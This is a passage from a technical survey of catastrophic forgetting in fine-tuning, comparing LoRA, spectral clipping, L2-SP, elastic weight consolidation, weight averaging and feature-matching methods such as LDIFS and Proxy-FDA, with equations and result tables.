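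Marek and colleagues found that LoRA could forget more than full fine-tuning even while learning less. They pre-trained a model with 205 million parameters on 30 billion tokens of general web text, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematical text. LoRA ended with a higher loss than full fine-tuning on both the mathematical text and the web text.

Several differences in set-up could explain the conflict with the earlier studies:

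- **Learning rate.** Marek and colleagues used the same low rate for every method, whereas Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA's best rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. This could explain why LoRA learned less, but a low rate would normally reduce forgetting.
- **Training time.** Each run continued until the loss on held-out maths text began to rise. If LoRA learned slowly, it may have trained for many more steps, giving unwanted changes more time to build up.
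- **The new task.** Predicting mathematical text may require broader changes than sorting sentences into categories. A low-rank correction might then have to become very strong in a few directions. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2, higher LoRA ranks generally gave better trade-offs, which fits this explanation.

Model size and the measure of forgetting are less likely explanations. LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning in Shuttleworth and colleagues' single-task experiments, although they used RoBERTa-base, which is even smaller than the 205-million-parameter model, and also measured forgetting on pre-training text. Repeating the 205-million-parameter comparison at several ranks and learning rates would show which of the other differences matters.

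### How forgetting grows with rank and training time

Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, trained Llama 2 7B Chat with LoRA at ranks from 8 to 256, using either instruction data or recent news articles. To measure forgetting, he recorded which next tokens the starting model predicted in Wikipedia text, then calculated the fine-tuned model's loss on those predictions. This loss is above zero even before fine-tuning, because the starting model never gives its predicted token a probability of 100%.

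Forgetting rose in a nearly straight line as the loss on the new data fell. For the instruction data, the fitted line was

$$L_{\text{forget}} = 2.05 - 1.73\,L_{\text{new}}$$

Reducing the new-task loss by 0.1 increased forgetting by about 0.17 nats, largely regardless of rank. A linear fit explained about 95% of the variation. If this relationship held everywhere, a low rank would reduce forgetting mainly by making the model learn less of the new task.

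Kalajdzievski also fitted forgetting to the number of trained parameters $P$ and the number of training steps $N$:

$$L_{\text{forget}}(P,N) = s - c\left[\left(\frac{a}{P}\right)^{\alpha} + \left(\frac{b}{N}\right)^{\beta}\right]^{\rho}$$

The other letters are constants fitted to the data (this $\alpha$ is not LoRA's scaling setting). With the constants fitted to the instruction data, moving from rank 8 to rank 256 raises the predicted forgetting after 260 steps from about 0.87 to 0.92. Doubling the steps at rank 8, from 130 to 260, raises it from about 0.82 to 0.87. Training for twice as long therefore adds about as much predicted forgetting as training 32 times as many parameters.

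These formulas describe short runs, with at most 260 steps of 32 examples each. When Kalajdzievski applied the straight line to other methods and much higher ranks, it explained only 19% of the variation. For example, it underestimated forgetting when he trained just the top three layers. The formula with parameters and steps explained 87%. LoRA at rank 2,500, which trains nearly as many parameters as full fine-tuning, learned and forgot about as much as full fine-tuning did. The much larger gap on programming questions in Biderman and colleagues' study came after several passes through the data, well beyond the conditions Kalajdzievski tested.

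A higher rank does not always increase forgetting. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) found nearly identical forgetting at ranks from 1 to 32 when the old and new tasks relied on almost unrelated directions in the weights. The gradients had an effective rank of about 1 at every nominal rank, so most of the extra capacity went unused. On real benchmarks, forgetting varied more with rank, by 10% to 19%. Rank also affected forgetting in *CapTrack*.

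### When LoRA learns as much as full fine-tuning

Thinking Machines found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on the new task in reinforcement learning, even at small ranks, because this training needs very little capacity. Applying LoRA only to the attention layers worked less well, even when a higher rank kept the number of trained parameters equal. Biderman and colleagues likewise found that most of the gain on programming came from the feed-forward layers.

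LoRA also needs more careful tuning. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared the two methods on classifying prompts as safe or unsafe, using preset learning rates. Full fine-tuning scored 2 to 3 points higher. But in one of the two models tested, LoRA scored 3.4 points lower at its preset rate than at its tuned rate, while full fine-tuning scored only 0.2 points lower. Comparing the methods at preset rates can therefore make LoRA look less capable than it is. Tastan and colleagues, in *LoFT*, narrowed the performance gap by changing the optimiser so that its running averages follow those of full fine-tuning more closely.

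### Spectral clipping

If very strong corrections cause much of LoRA's forgetting, limiting their strength should help. Hyowon Wi and Noseong Park do this in *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?* Their method, SCLoRA, writes the correction as separate directions and strengths:

$$W' = W + U\Sigma V^{\top}, \qquad s_n \leftarrow \min(\max(s_n, 0),\, \bar\sigma)$$

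The columns of $U$ and $V$ hold the directions, and $\Sigma$ holds the strengths $s_n$. The ceiling $\bar\sigma$ is a chosen quantile of the original matrix's singular values. With a ceiling of 0.9, for example, strengths of 3.4, 0.7 and −0.1 would become 0.9, 0.7 and 0. A penalty keeps the directions nearly perpendicular to one another, so several of them cannot combine into one stronger direction.

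The results below report retention on old text as accuracy for RoBERTa (higher is better) and as perplexity for Llama 2 (lower is better).

| Model and new task | New task, LoRA | New task, SCLoRA | Old text, start | Old text, LoRA | Old text, SCLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, recognising paraphrases | 89.1% | 90.3% | 61.6% | 3.8% | 32.0% |
| RoBERTa, classifying sentiment | 94.8% | 95.4% | 61.6% | 32.4% | 51.3% |
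| Llama 2 7B, commonsense reasoning | 77.6% | 81.0% | 6.6 | 11.4 | 8.3 |

SCLoRA did better on both the old text and the new task in all three cases, although RoBERTa still lost nearly half its accuracy on old text after learning to recognise paraphrases. Clipping caused only part of the improvement, since in the paraphrase experiment, separating the directions from the strengths without a ceiling raised accuracy on old text from 3.8% to 17.6%. The table includes only one setting of each method, and ordinary LoRA might have retained more at a lower learning rate.

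Wi and Park support the ceiling with a mathematical bound that links stronger corrections to greater forgetting. But the bound depends on the weight changes that affect the model's outputs least, and in large networks some changes usually have almost no effect. The bound may therefore guarantee very little, and the experiments are better evidence.

Xie and Alanwar used their intruder thresholds to set a separate limit for each layer. This reduced forgetting by 62% in the most fragile model they tested, without reducing performance on the new task. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) improves LoRA's trade-off by adding a regulariser to the training loss, an approach that also works without LoRA.

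## Does keeping the weights close preserve knowledge?

Keeping a model's weights close to their starting values often reduces forgetting. Some weight changes do far more damage than others of the same size, so how much the model can still learn depends on which changes the method restricts.

### Pulling the weights back to the start

The simplest regulariser of this kind penalises the squared distance from the starting weights. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, call it L2-SP, where SP stands for "starting point". Apart from a constant factor, the loss is

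$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \lambda \sum_i (\theta_i - \theta_i^0)^2$$

where $\theta^0$ is the starting weights and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Ordinary weight decay uses $\lambda \sum_i \theta_i^2$ instead, which pulls every weight towards zero. That is reasonable when training from scratch, but in fine-tuning it wears away weights that the new data do not use.

The two-weight model from before starts at $(1,1)$ and has to learn to give 3 for the input $(1,0)$. This example has no effect on $w_2$, so weight decay eventually shrinks $w_2$ to 0, while L2-SP leaves it at 1. But L2-SP also limits how far $w_1$ moves. With $\lambda=1$, the loss is lowest at $w_1=2$, so the model's output for the new example rises from 1 to 2, half the increase it needed. For the old input $(1,1)$, the right answer is 2. The model now gives 3, which is half the error it would have made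 after training without a penalty, when it would have given 4.

Li and colleagues got better results than that on real images. They fine-tuned a network pre-trained on ImageNet or Places 365, a collection of scene photographs. To measure forgetting, they put the original output layer back and tested the network on its old categories.

| New task | New accuracy, weight decay | New accuracy, L2-SP | Old accuracy lost, weight decay | Old accuracy lost, L2-SP |
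|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes | 79.6% | 84.2% | 24.1 points | 5.3 points |
| Dog breeds | 81.4% | 85.1% | 14.1 points | 4.7 points |
| Objects, 30 images per category | 81.5% | 83.5% | 15.4 points | 4.2 points |
| Objects, 60 images per category | 85.3% | 86.4% | 16.9 points | 3.6 points |

L2-SP improved both learning and retention here, probably because the new tasks resembled the old ones and had at most 100 training images per category. With so few examples, staying near a good starting point also prevents overfitting. *Non-binary deep transfer learning for image classification* (2021) confirms the benefit on the collection of objects, but reports that L2-SP did worse than weight decay on tasks less similar to ImageNet.

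### Elastic weight consolidation

L2-SP treats every weight as equally important. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced, penalises changes more heavily in the weights that matter most to the old task. The penalty comes from approximating the old loss near the starting weights. If $\Delta_i = \theta_i - \theta_i^0$ is the change in weight $i$, then

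$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta) \approx L_{\text{old}}(\theta^0) + \sum_i g_i \Delta_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} H_{ij}\Delta_i\Delta_j$$

where $g$ is the slope of the old loss at the start and $H$ is its curvature. Three simplifications turn this into a usable penalty:

1. If earlier training reached a minimum of the old loss, the slope is zero and the middle term disappears.
2. Near a minimum, the Fisher information matrix $F$ can stand in for $H$, and computing it takes only first derivatives.
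3. A large network has far too many pairs of weights to store, so EWC keeps only the diagonal entries, one per weight.

Adding what remains to the new loss gives

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i(\theta_i - \theta_i^0)^2, \qquad F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(y \mid x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $x$ is an input from the old data and $y$ is an answer drawn from the starting model's predictions. $F_i$ is large when a small change in weight $i$ would change those predictions a lot. Kirkpatrick and colleagues derive the same formula with Bayesian statistics, using what was learned about the weights from the old data as the prior for the new task.

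Suppose a model has two weights with Fisher values of 100 and 1, and $\lambda=1$. Moving the first weight by 0.1 adds $\frac{1}{2}\times100\times0.1^2=0.5$ to the old loss, while moving the second by 0.1 adds 0.005. Suppose the new task needs the two weights to rise by 1.01 in total. The shortest route is to raise each by 0.505, which minimizes L2-SP's penalty but adds about 12.9 to the old loss. EWC's penalty is smallest when the first rises by 0.01 and the second by 1, which adds only about 0.5.

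Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits in a series of tasks, each with the pixels scrambled in a different order. With ordinary training, the network's performance on earlier tasks fell as it learned new ones. Penalising changes to every weight equally preserved much more of the first task but stopped the network from learning the second properly. With EWC, the network learned the second task while still performing well on the first. They also trained agents on sets of ten Atari games, counting human-level play as 1 point per game. Without EWC, the total stayed below 1 out of 10. With EWC, the agents learned several games, though they did not match ten separately trained networks.

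Fisher weighting made much less difference in Li and colleagues' experiments, where it preserved only 0.4 to 0.6 points more old-task accuracy than L2-SP. But they chose the penalty strength by new-task accuracy, so neither method was at its best setting for retention.

### What EWC needs from the old data

Computing the Fisher values requires a sample of old inputs but not their correct answers, because the calculation uses the model's own predictions. The sample can be small. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, trained a small image network on five tasks in a row. Its final accuracy was 84.9% when he computed the Fisher values from all the old images, 84.6% with 500 images per calculation, and 69.5% without EWC. Common shortcuts, such as using only the correct label or squaring the gradient of a whole batch, gave about 83.3%. They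 also changed the best value of $\lambda$, sometimes by orders of magnitude, so a value copied from another paper may not work.

Exact Fisher values are impractical for a language model because they require a separate gradient for every possible next token. The pre-training text is also often unavailable, so developers need a substitute. *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2* (2025) uses MMLU, a set of academic exam questions. EWC then protects the weights that affect answers to exam questions, but lets weights that matter only for other abilities change freely.

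*Fishers for Free?* (2025) avoids calculating Fisher values separately by reusing the running average of squared gradients that optimisers such as Adam already keep. These averages worked slightly better than the Fisher values in three continual-learning settings, and both clearly beat an equal penalty on every weight. If developers published the averages with their models, others could apply EWC without access to the training data.

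### LaLoRA

EWC has to store two extra numbers for every weight, the starting value and the Fisher value, which is a lot for a model with billions of weights. Joanna Sliwa and colleagues reduce this cost in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* by applying the penalty only to LoRA's small matrices. Their method, LaLoRA, has two stages:

1. Before fine-tuning, run a few batches of substitute data through the model and record the squared gradient for each entry of $A$ and $B$.
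2. Fine-tune on the new task, with a penalty on each entry's squared change multiplied by its recorded value.

Since $B$ starts at zero, changing $A$ alone does not affect the outputs. The recorded values for $A$ should therefore all be zero, and the simplest version of the penalty restrains only $B$.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on school maths problems. They used three sets of commonsense and science questions both as substitute data and to measure retention. They compared LaLoRA with a penalty applied equally to all the LoRA weights, testing both at a weaker and a stronger setting.

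| Method | Commonsense and science | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA without a penalty | 60.9% | 24.8% |
| LaLoRA, weaker | 63.5% | 25.3% |
| LaLoRA, stronger | 64.9% | 24.0% |
| Equal penalty, weaker | 63.3% | 24.8% |
| Equal penalty, stronger | 65.7% | 18.4% |

The stronger LaLoRA setting retained 4 points more than plain LoRA and learned 0.8 points less, a difference within the variation between runs. The equal penalty retained slightly more at its stronger setting but lost 6.4 points of maths. At the weaker settings, the two penalties gave nearly the same results, so the curvature information mattered only when the penalty was strong. When the researchers varied $\lambda$ from 1 to a million, higher values reduced forgetting but made the model learn less or more slowly.

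Using the same question sets to compute the penalty and to test retention could exaggerate the benefit. Computing the penalty from only one set still improved retention on the other two, so LaLoRA was not just protecting answers to the questions used for the penalty. But all three sets test similar abilities, so the result is little evidence of whether LaLoRA would protect translation or code.

### Averaging the weights after training

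Developers can also fine-tune without any penalty and then move the weights part of the way back. Wortsman and colleagues call this WiSE-FT:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

where $\theta_0$ is the starting weights, $\theta_1$ is the fine-tuned weights and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. Trying another value of $\alpha$ takes no further training, and the averaged model costs no more to run than the original.

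They fine-tuned a large CLIP model on ImageNet and tested it on five shifted collections, including sketches, artistic renditions and objects in varied scenes.

| Share of fine-tuned weights ($\alpha$) | ImageNet | Average on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 76.6% | 73.3% |
| 0.25 | 84.2% | 77.1% |
| 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% |
| 0.75 | 87.0% | 74.1% |
| 1 (fine-tuned model) | 86.2% | 68.6% |

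The equal average beat both original models on both measures. Wortsman and colleagues also tried L2-SP and a range of learning rates and training lengths on a smaller CLIP model, and none matched the best averaged models. But these tests measure robustness on ImageNet's own categories, so they do not show whether averaging preserves unrelated abilities.

It is surprising that averaging works, because a network's outputs are not a linear function of its weights. For example, a network that outputs $v\,b\,x$ computes $2x$ both when $b=1, v=2$ and when $b=-1, v=-2$, but averaging these settings gives $b=v=0$, so the output is zero for every input. Averaging two large networks trained from different random starts fails similarly, and the averaged network does no better than guessing.

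Fine-tuned models are different because they begin from the same weights. *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning* (2025) cites research suggesting that such models often stay in the same basin of the loss, so that the loss remains low along the straight line between them. If the old and new losses are both roughly quadratic along that line, with the old one lowest at the start and the new one lowest at the end, then

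$$\text{share of damage} = \alpha^2, \qquad \text{share of learning kept} = 1-(1-\alpha)^2$$

Moving the weights halfway back to their pre-trained values therefore keeps 75% of the learning but only 25% of the damage. This is because the last part of the move away from those values helps the new task only a little but harms the old one the most.

That calculation does not explain how an average can beat both models. Wortsman and colleagues found a likely reason by studying the simpler case in which only the final linear layer changes. Averaging the weights is then the same as averaging the two models' scores, so the more confident model tends to determine the prediction. Suppose that, for a sketch of a lemon, the starting model gives "lemon" a score of 5 and "orange" a score of 1, while the fine-tuned model gives them 2 and 3. The averages are 3.5 for "lemon" and 2 for "orange", so the averaged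 model answers correctly. Wortsman and colleagues found that the starting model was more confident on shifted images and the fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet.

### Mixed results in language models

*Model Merging* (2026) describes averaging with the starting model as a common way to restore general skills, but says it has been studied less systematically. The evidence for language models is weaker than for CLIP. In the *CapTrack* experiments, merging reduced both forgetting and learning. Harmon and colleagues averaged each of three 7-billion-parameter models with the model it came from. Adding even a small share of the earlier weights made Qwen2.5-Coder and OpenThinker3 worse, severely so for OpenThinker3. The original OpenThinker improved slightly overall but still lost some correct answers. Harmon and colleagues suspect that the weights had moved further than in earlier successes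 with merging. If so, the averaged weights may fall outside the region of low loss.

In *ORBIT*, Verma, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma3-1B, a small language model from Google, to recommend products by generating item codes. Its general abilities fell to chance level within 2,000 steps, and no single average of the starting and final weights performed well on both recommendation and general tasks. They therefore averaged the weights repeatedly during training. After each step, ORBIT measures how far the model has moved from its starting weights. If the distance exceeds a limit, it replaces the current weights with an average of the current and starting weights.

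ORBIT normally measures distance as the share of weights that have changed sign, but Verma and colleagues also tried Euclidean distance. These are the results for sports products. The last column shows how often the right product appeared in the model's top ten.

| Training | General tests | Right product in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7% | 0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.5% | 3.76% |
| L2 penalty towards the start | 15.8% | 3.53% |
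| Averaging every 2,000 steps | 30.3% | 2.15% |
| ORBIT, up to 0.75% of signs changed | 29.0% | 2.58% |
| ORBIT, Euclidean distance up to 50 | 35.7% | 1.26% |
| ORBIT, Euclidean distance up to 500 | 15.8% | 2.58% |

Repeated averaging preserved much of the model's general ability but reduced its success at recommending products by about a third. Part of the retention may come from a lower learning rate, which was 0.001 in the runs with repeated averaging but peaked at 0.02 in ordinary fine-tuning. The L2 penalty barely changed either score, probably because it was too weak in this test.

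Two of the ORBIT runs recommended products equally well, but one kept most of its general ability and the other lost all of it. The measure of distance matters, although a Euclidean limit between 50 and 500 might have done better. In a model with 4 billion parameters, limiting distance had little advantage over averaging on a fixed schedule. ORBIT scored 47.9% on the general tests and 2.58% on recommendations, against 48.1% and 2.54% for the fixed schedule.

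### Close weights and similar behaviour

The main objection to all these methods is that the distance between two models' weights is a poor measure of how differently the models behave. The settings $(1,2)$ and $(-1,-2)$ in the example above compute the same function, but L2-SP would heavily penalise a move from one to the other because they are far apart.

Flipping signs like this serves no purpose in training, so that case does little harm. A bigger problem arises when the best solution is further from the start than a worse one. In the two-weight model, the squared distance from the start is 8 for $(3,-1)$, which gets both the old and the new answer right, and 4 for $(3,1)$, which gets the old one wrong. L2-SP therefore penalises the solution that keeps the old answer twice as much as the one that loses it.

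EWC makes the same mistake here. The old input was $(1,1)$, so both weights affect the old answer equally and have equal Fisher values. The move to $(3,-1)$ is harmless because the two changes cancel, but EWC misses this because it uses only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, which leaves out interactions between weights. The full matrix would give a penalty proportional to $(\Delta_1+\Delta_2)^2$, which is 0 for $(3,-1)$ and 4 for $(3,1)$. In practice, including some interactions may not help much. LaLoRA did no better when its penalty included interactions between weights in the same matrix, though that may be partly because of LoRA's low-rank structure.

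Weight changes of the same size can also do very different amounts of damage, as Xie and Alanwar found with LoRA updates. Fisher values are meant to identify the directions in which changes do the most damage, but they are not fully reliable. Kirkpatrick and colleagues added noise to the weights of an agent that played the Atari game Breakout, only in directions that the Fisher matrix indicated would have no effect. The noise lowered the agent's score about as much as noise in directions that the matrix rated as merely less important. They concluded that they had been too confident about which weights were unimportant.

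These methods can penalise some good solutions and still work, as long as they lead to one. Kirkpatrick and colleagues argue that large networks have so many equally good weight settings that one suited to the new task probably lies near the old weights. This is plausible when the tasks are similar, and it fits the success of L2-SP on everyday photographs. It is less plausible for a language model learning to write product codes, where even the best compromise greatly reduced learning.

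Distance can still be a useful warning sign within a single training run. Verma and colleagues found that the general scores of models saved during one run fell as more weights changed sign. Across training methods, however, *RL's Razor* found that the size of the weight change only weakly predicted forgetting.

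## Is it better to match the original model's features and outputs?

For image models, keeping the internal features close to the starting model's usually preserves more pre-trained knowledge than keeping the weights close, and it reduces performance on the new task less. Matching the outputs is less reliable. It works well when the new task's inputs resemble the old ones, but much less well when they don't. In some models, matching outputs also makes it harder to change the answers that the new task has to change.

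### Learning without Forgetting

Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, showed how to add new categories to an image classifier without its original training images. Their network has layers that all tasks share, plus a separate output layer for each task. The method has four steps:

1. Run every new-task image through the starting model and record the probabilities it gives to the old categories.
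2. Add an output layer with random weights for the new categories.
3. Train only this new layer until it stops improving.
4. Train the whole network to give the right new labels and, on the same images, the recorded old probabilities.

The loss, apart from ordinary weight decay, is

$$L = L_{\text{new}} - \lambda \sum_i y'_i \ln \hat y'_i, \qquad y'_i = \frac{y_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j y_j^{1/T}}$$

where $y_i$ is the recorded probability of old category $i$, $\hat y_i$ is its current probability (adjusted in the same way), and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the second term. Apart from a constant, that term is the KL divergence from the adjusted old probabilities to the adjusted current ones. Li and Hoiem set $T=2$, which raises small probabilities. For example, 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 become about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07, so the unlikely categories count for more.

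The method needs no images or labels from the old task, because the new images serve as inputs and the starting model supplies the targets. But the new images may poorly represent the images that matter to the old task.

The table shows how many points of accuracy AlexNet, an early image network, lost on its old task. Joint training uses the old and new images together.

| Old task → new task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Learning without Forgetting | Joint training |
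|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet → everyday objects | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| ImageNet → bird species | 6.1 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Places365 → bird species | 8.4 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet → handwritten digits | 10.1 | 7.3 | 0.1 |

In all four cases, the new-task score was within 1 point of ordinary fine-tuning. The last row shows the method's main weakness. Joint training lost almost nothing there, so some weights suit both photographs and digits. Learning without Forgetting did not find them because the network's outputs for a handwritten 7 contain little information about how it classifies photographs.

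VGG, a larger network, forgot more. After learning to classify bird species, it lost 18.1 points on ImageNet with ordinary fine-tuning, 8.2 with Learning without Forgetting and 0.2 with joint training. Li and Hoiem chose the training settings based only on performance on the new task, so other settings might have preserved more of its ImageNet performance.

Learning without Forgetting also compares matching the original model's outputs with penalizing distance from the starting weights, using several penalty strengths on two pairs of tasks. Matching outputs gave better results, which the paper attributes to the way many small weight changes can add up to a large change in outputs. Cutting the learning rate of the shared layers to a tenth also worked less well. When the new task was classifying bird species, this approach lost 4.8 points of ImageNet accuracy and scored 54.9% on the new task,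 against 57.7% for Learning without Forgetting.

Another rival method, Less Forgetting Learning, matches the features in the last hidden layer instead of the outputs. It scored 0.4 to 2.6 points lower than output matching on all seven new tasks, with mixed results on the old ones. These early experiments therefore slightly favour matching outputs over features, but the comparison covers only features from a single layer.

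### LDIFS

Mukhoti and colleagues match features from several layers at once. They call the method LDIFS, for $\ell_2$ distance in feature space. For the version of CLIP known as ViT-B/32, it works like this:

1. Pass each training image from the new task through both a frozen copy of the starting encoder and the encoder in training.
2. Collect the features at five evenly spaced points in each encoder. At each point there are 50 vectors of 768 numbers, or 38,400 numbers in total.
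3. Scale each set of 38,400 numbers to length 1, then join the five sets into one vector, $\Phi$, of 192,000 numbers.
4. Penalise the squared distance between the two encoders' vectors.

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\lVert \Phi_{\theta}(x_i) - \Phi_{\theta_0}(x_i) \right\rVert^2$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the starting weights and $\lambda$ is 10, the value that gave the best accuracy on held-out images from the new tasks. The penalty leaves the output layer free to change.

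Matching features works better when it includes the earlier layers. When the researchers matched only the last layer's features while training on satellite photographs, the model forgot much more, and its full set of features still drifted from the original model's.

They compared LDIFS with six existing methods on ten image-classification tasks. Four of the six were ordinary fine-tuning and L2-SP, each with the output layer initialised either from CLIP's text vectors for the class names or from a linear probe already fitted to the new task. The other two train CLIP's image and text encoders together. "Elsewhere" in the table is the average change, in points, in linear-probe accuracy on eight other datasets.

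| Method | Initial output layer | House numbers | Elsewhere | Traffic signs | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Class names | 97.3% | −11.12 | 98.52% | −5.90 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Linear probe | 97.5% | −8.73 | 98.53% | −0.94 |
| L2-SP | Linear probe | 96.54% | −2.11 | 95.0% | +1.18 |
| LDIFS | Linear probe | 96.95% | −0.29 | 97.81% | +1.27 |

On house numbers, LDIFS removed nearly all of the average loss and scored about half a point below ordinary fine-tuning. On traffic signs, most of the improvement over the first row came from the better initial output layer. LDIFS and L2-SP retained about the same amount, but L2-SP scored 2.8 points lower on the signs. A weaker L2-SP penalty might have raised that score but caused more forgetting, so comparing full trade-off curves would be fairer.

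Freezing the encoder would preserve its features perfectly, but a linear probe on the frozen features scores only 65.5% on house numbers and 86.7% on traffic signs. The features have to change for the model to learn these tasks well, and LDIFS evidently lets them change enough.

The averages hide large differences between datasets. Learning traffic signs helps CLIP read house numbers, perhaps because speed-limit signs contain digits. Ordinary fine-tuning from class names raised accuracy on house numbers by 16.8 points but lowered it by 19.8 points on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. Without house numbers, the average changes after learning traffic signs are −9.1, −3.7, +0.2 and +0.6, from the top row of the table to the bottom. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore did more damage than the table suggests, while LDIFS still did slightly better than L2-SP. LDIFS does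 not prevent every loss. After learning house numbers with it, the model lost 2.9 points on car models and 2.7 on CIFAR-100, but gained 6.2 on traffic signs.

### Other encoders and sequences of tasks

Mukhoti and colleagues also fine-tuned nine encoders from four model families on ImageNet and tested them on five other datasets. With a linear-probe start, ordinary fine-tuning lowered average accuracy on those datasets by 1.40 to 4.36 points, depending on the encoder. With LDIFS, the change ranged from a 0.94-point loss to a 0.22-point gain, and ImageNet accuracy stayed within 0.6 points of ordinary fine-tuning. L2-SP scored 0.9 to 3.2 points lower on ImageNet and caused more forgetting than LDIFS in every encoder.

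In another experiment, they trained CLIP to recognize house numbers, then ten kinds of everyday object, then aerial scenes. The middle three columns below show how many points accuracy changed from the best that any earlier model in the sequence had reached.

| Method | House numbers | Everyday objects | Six other datasets | Aerial scenes, final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning (class names) | −7.13 | −2.31 | −5.08 | 95.3% |
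| Learning without Forgetting | −3.81 | −2.90 | −4.20 | 94.2% |
| Joint training on all tasks so far | −0.02 | −0.10 | −4.74 | 95.2% |
| LDIFS | −0.41 | −0.21 | +0.10 | 95.0% |

Joint training protected the earlier tasks in the sequence almost perfectly, but the model still lost much of what it had learned in pre-training, because the training images did not cover it. LDIFS protected both the earlier tasks and the pre-trained knowledge. Two other sequences, with a different task in the middle, gave similar results.

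Here matching features clearly worked better than matching outputs, whereas Li and Hoiem found the opposite with a single layer. One plausible reason is that 192,000 numbers from five depths give a much fuller description of how a network processes an image than a short list of class probabilities does. When the researchers applied the LDIFS penalty only to satellite photographs, the features for traffic signs and everyday objects also stayed close to the starting model's.

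Developers can combine feature matching with the weight averaging described earlier. In tests on models fine-tuned on house numbers, averaging the old and new weights reduced the average loss on five other datasets from 10.98 points to 7.20 for ordinary fine-tuning, and turned a loss of 0.18 into a gain of 0.33 for LDIFS. The researchers chose how much weight to give each model based on new-task accuracy, so a larger share of the old weights might have reduced the loss from ordinary fine-tuning further.

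### Keeping neighbours together

LDIFS ties each image's features to their old position, which may be stricter than necessary. If fine-tuning rotated every feature vector by 90 degrees, LDIFS would penalise the change heavily. But images that were close together would stay close together, and a new linear probe would separate the images just as well.

Huang, Seto and colleagues (2025), in *Proxy-FDA*, therefore preserve the relations between images instead. In each batch of 64 images, their method finds every image's nearest neighbours according to the starting model. It then pulls neighbours together and pushes other images apart in the features of the model in training. For each pair of images, the loss is

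$$\ell_{ij} = \ln\left(1 + \exp\left[w_{ij}\left(b - \frac{\cos(x_i, x_j)}{\tau}\right)\right]\right)$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the current features, and $\tau$ and $b$ are numbers that the model learns. The weight $w_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of the two images in the starting model if they are neighbours, and minus that similarity if they are not.

Each batch contains four images from each of 16 similar categories. Every neighbourhood has more than four members, so it must include images from several categories. In one example from ImageNet, white French bulldogs are close to white miniature poodles. Keeping them close preserves information about colour, which a model learning only to name breeds might discard.

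The full method also trains a small network, with 23,600 parameters, to blend real features into synthetic ones, called proxies, which increase the variety within each batch. The table gives averages over the same ten tasks that Mukhoti and colleagues used, and every method starts from a linear probe.

| Method | New-task accuracy | Average change elsewhere | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|
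| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.55% | −2.59 | – |
| L2-SP | 90.69% | +0.29 | not reported |
| LDIFS | 91.66% | +0.86 | not reported |
| Neighbour matching | 91.86% | +1.39 | 7% |
| Neighbour matching with proxies | 91.82% | +1.54 | 17% |

Most of the improvement over LDIFS comes from matching neighbours. Proxies add only 0.15 points here and increase training time by another 10 percentage points, though they help more when there are few training images. Neither version slows down the finished model.

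Features that keep their neighbours can still lose their alignment with CLIP's text encoder. Classifying by class name depends on this alignment, but a linear probe doesn't test it. Huang and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring, though they come from prompt tuning, which freezes the model and trains only a few extra input vectors. With 16 images per category, a standard version of prompt tuning lowered accuracy on categories outside the training set from 74.2% to 63.2%. Adding their penalty kept it at 73.7% and slightly improved accuracy on the training categories. These tests use class names, but because the encoders stay frozen, the results don't show whether alignment would survive full fine-tuning.

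*Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) also aims to preserve the geometry of CLIP's features by making fine-tuning shift every example's features by the same amount in the same direction. A common shift leaves the distances between examples unchanged.

Independent evidence also suggests that these relations matter. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested which internal changes best predict the loss of CLIP's ability to classify by class name. Centred kernel alignment ranked fine-tuned models by this loss most accurately. It compares how two models relate a set of images to one another, ignoring rotations of the feature space. It needs only unlabelled images from the new task, so a developer could monitor it during training. The same may not hold for language models, where *RL's Razor* found that distance between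 internal activations only weakly predicted forgetting.

### When the task has to change the same outputs

The general form of an output-matching penalty on new-task inputs is

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{new}}}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right]$$

In Learning without Forgetting, the two terms apply to separate output layers, so a network can learn to name a bird's species without changing its ImageNet probabilities. A model that writes text has only one set of output probabilities, so the second term penalizes the changes needed to reduce the first.

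For a single prompt with one right token $y$, the best compromise has an exact form:

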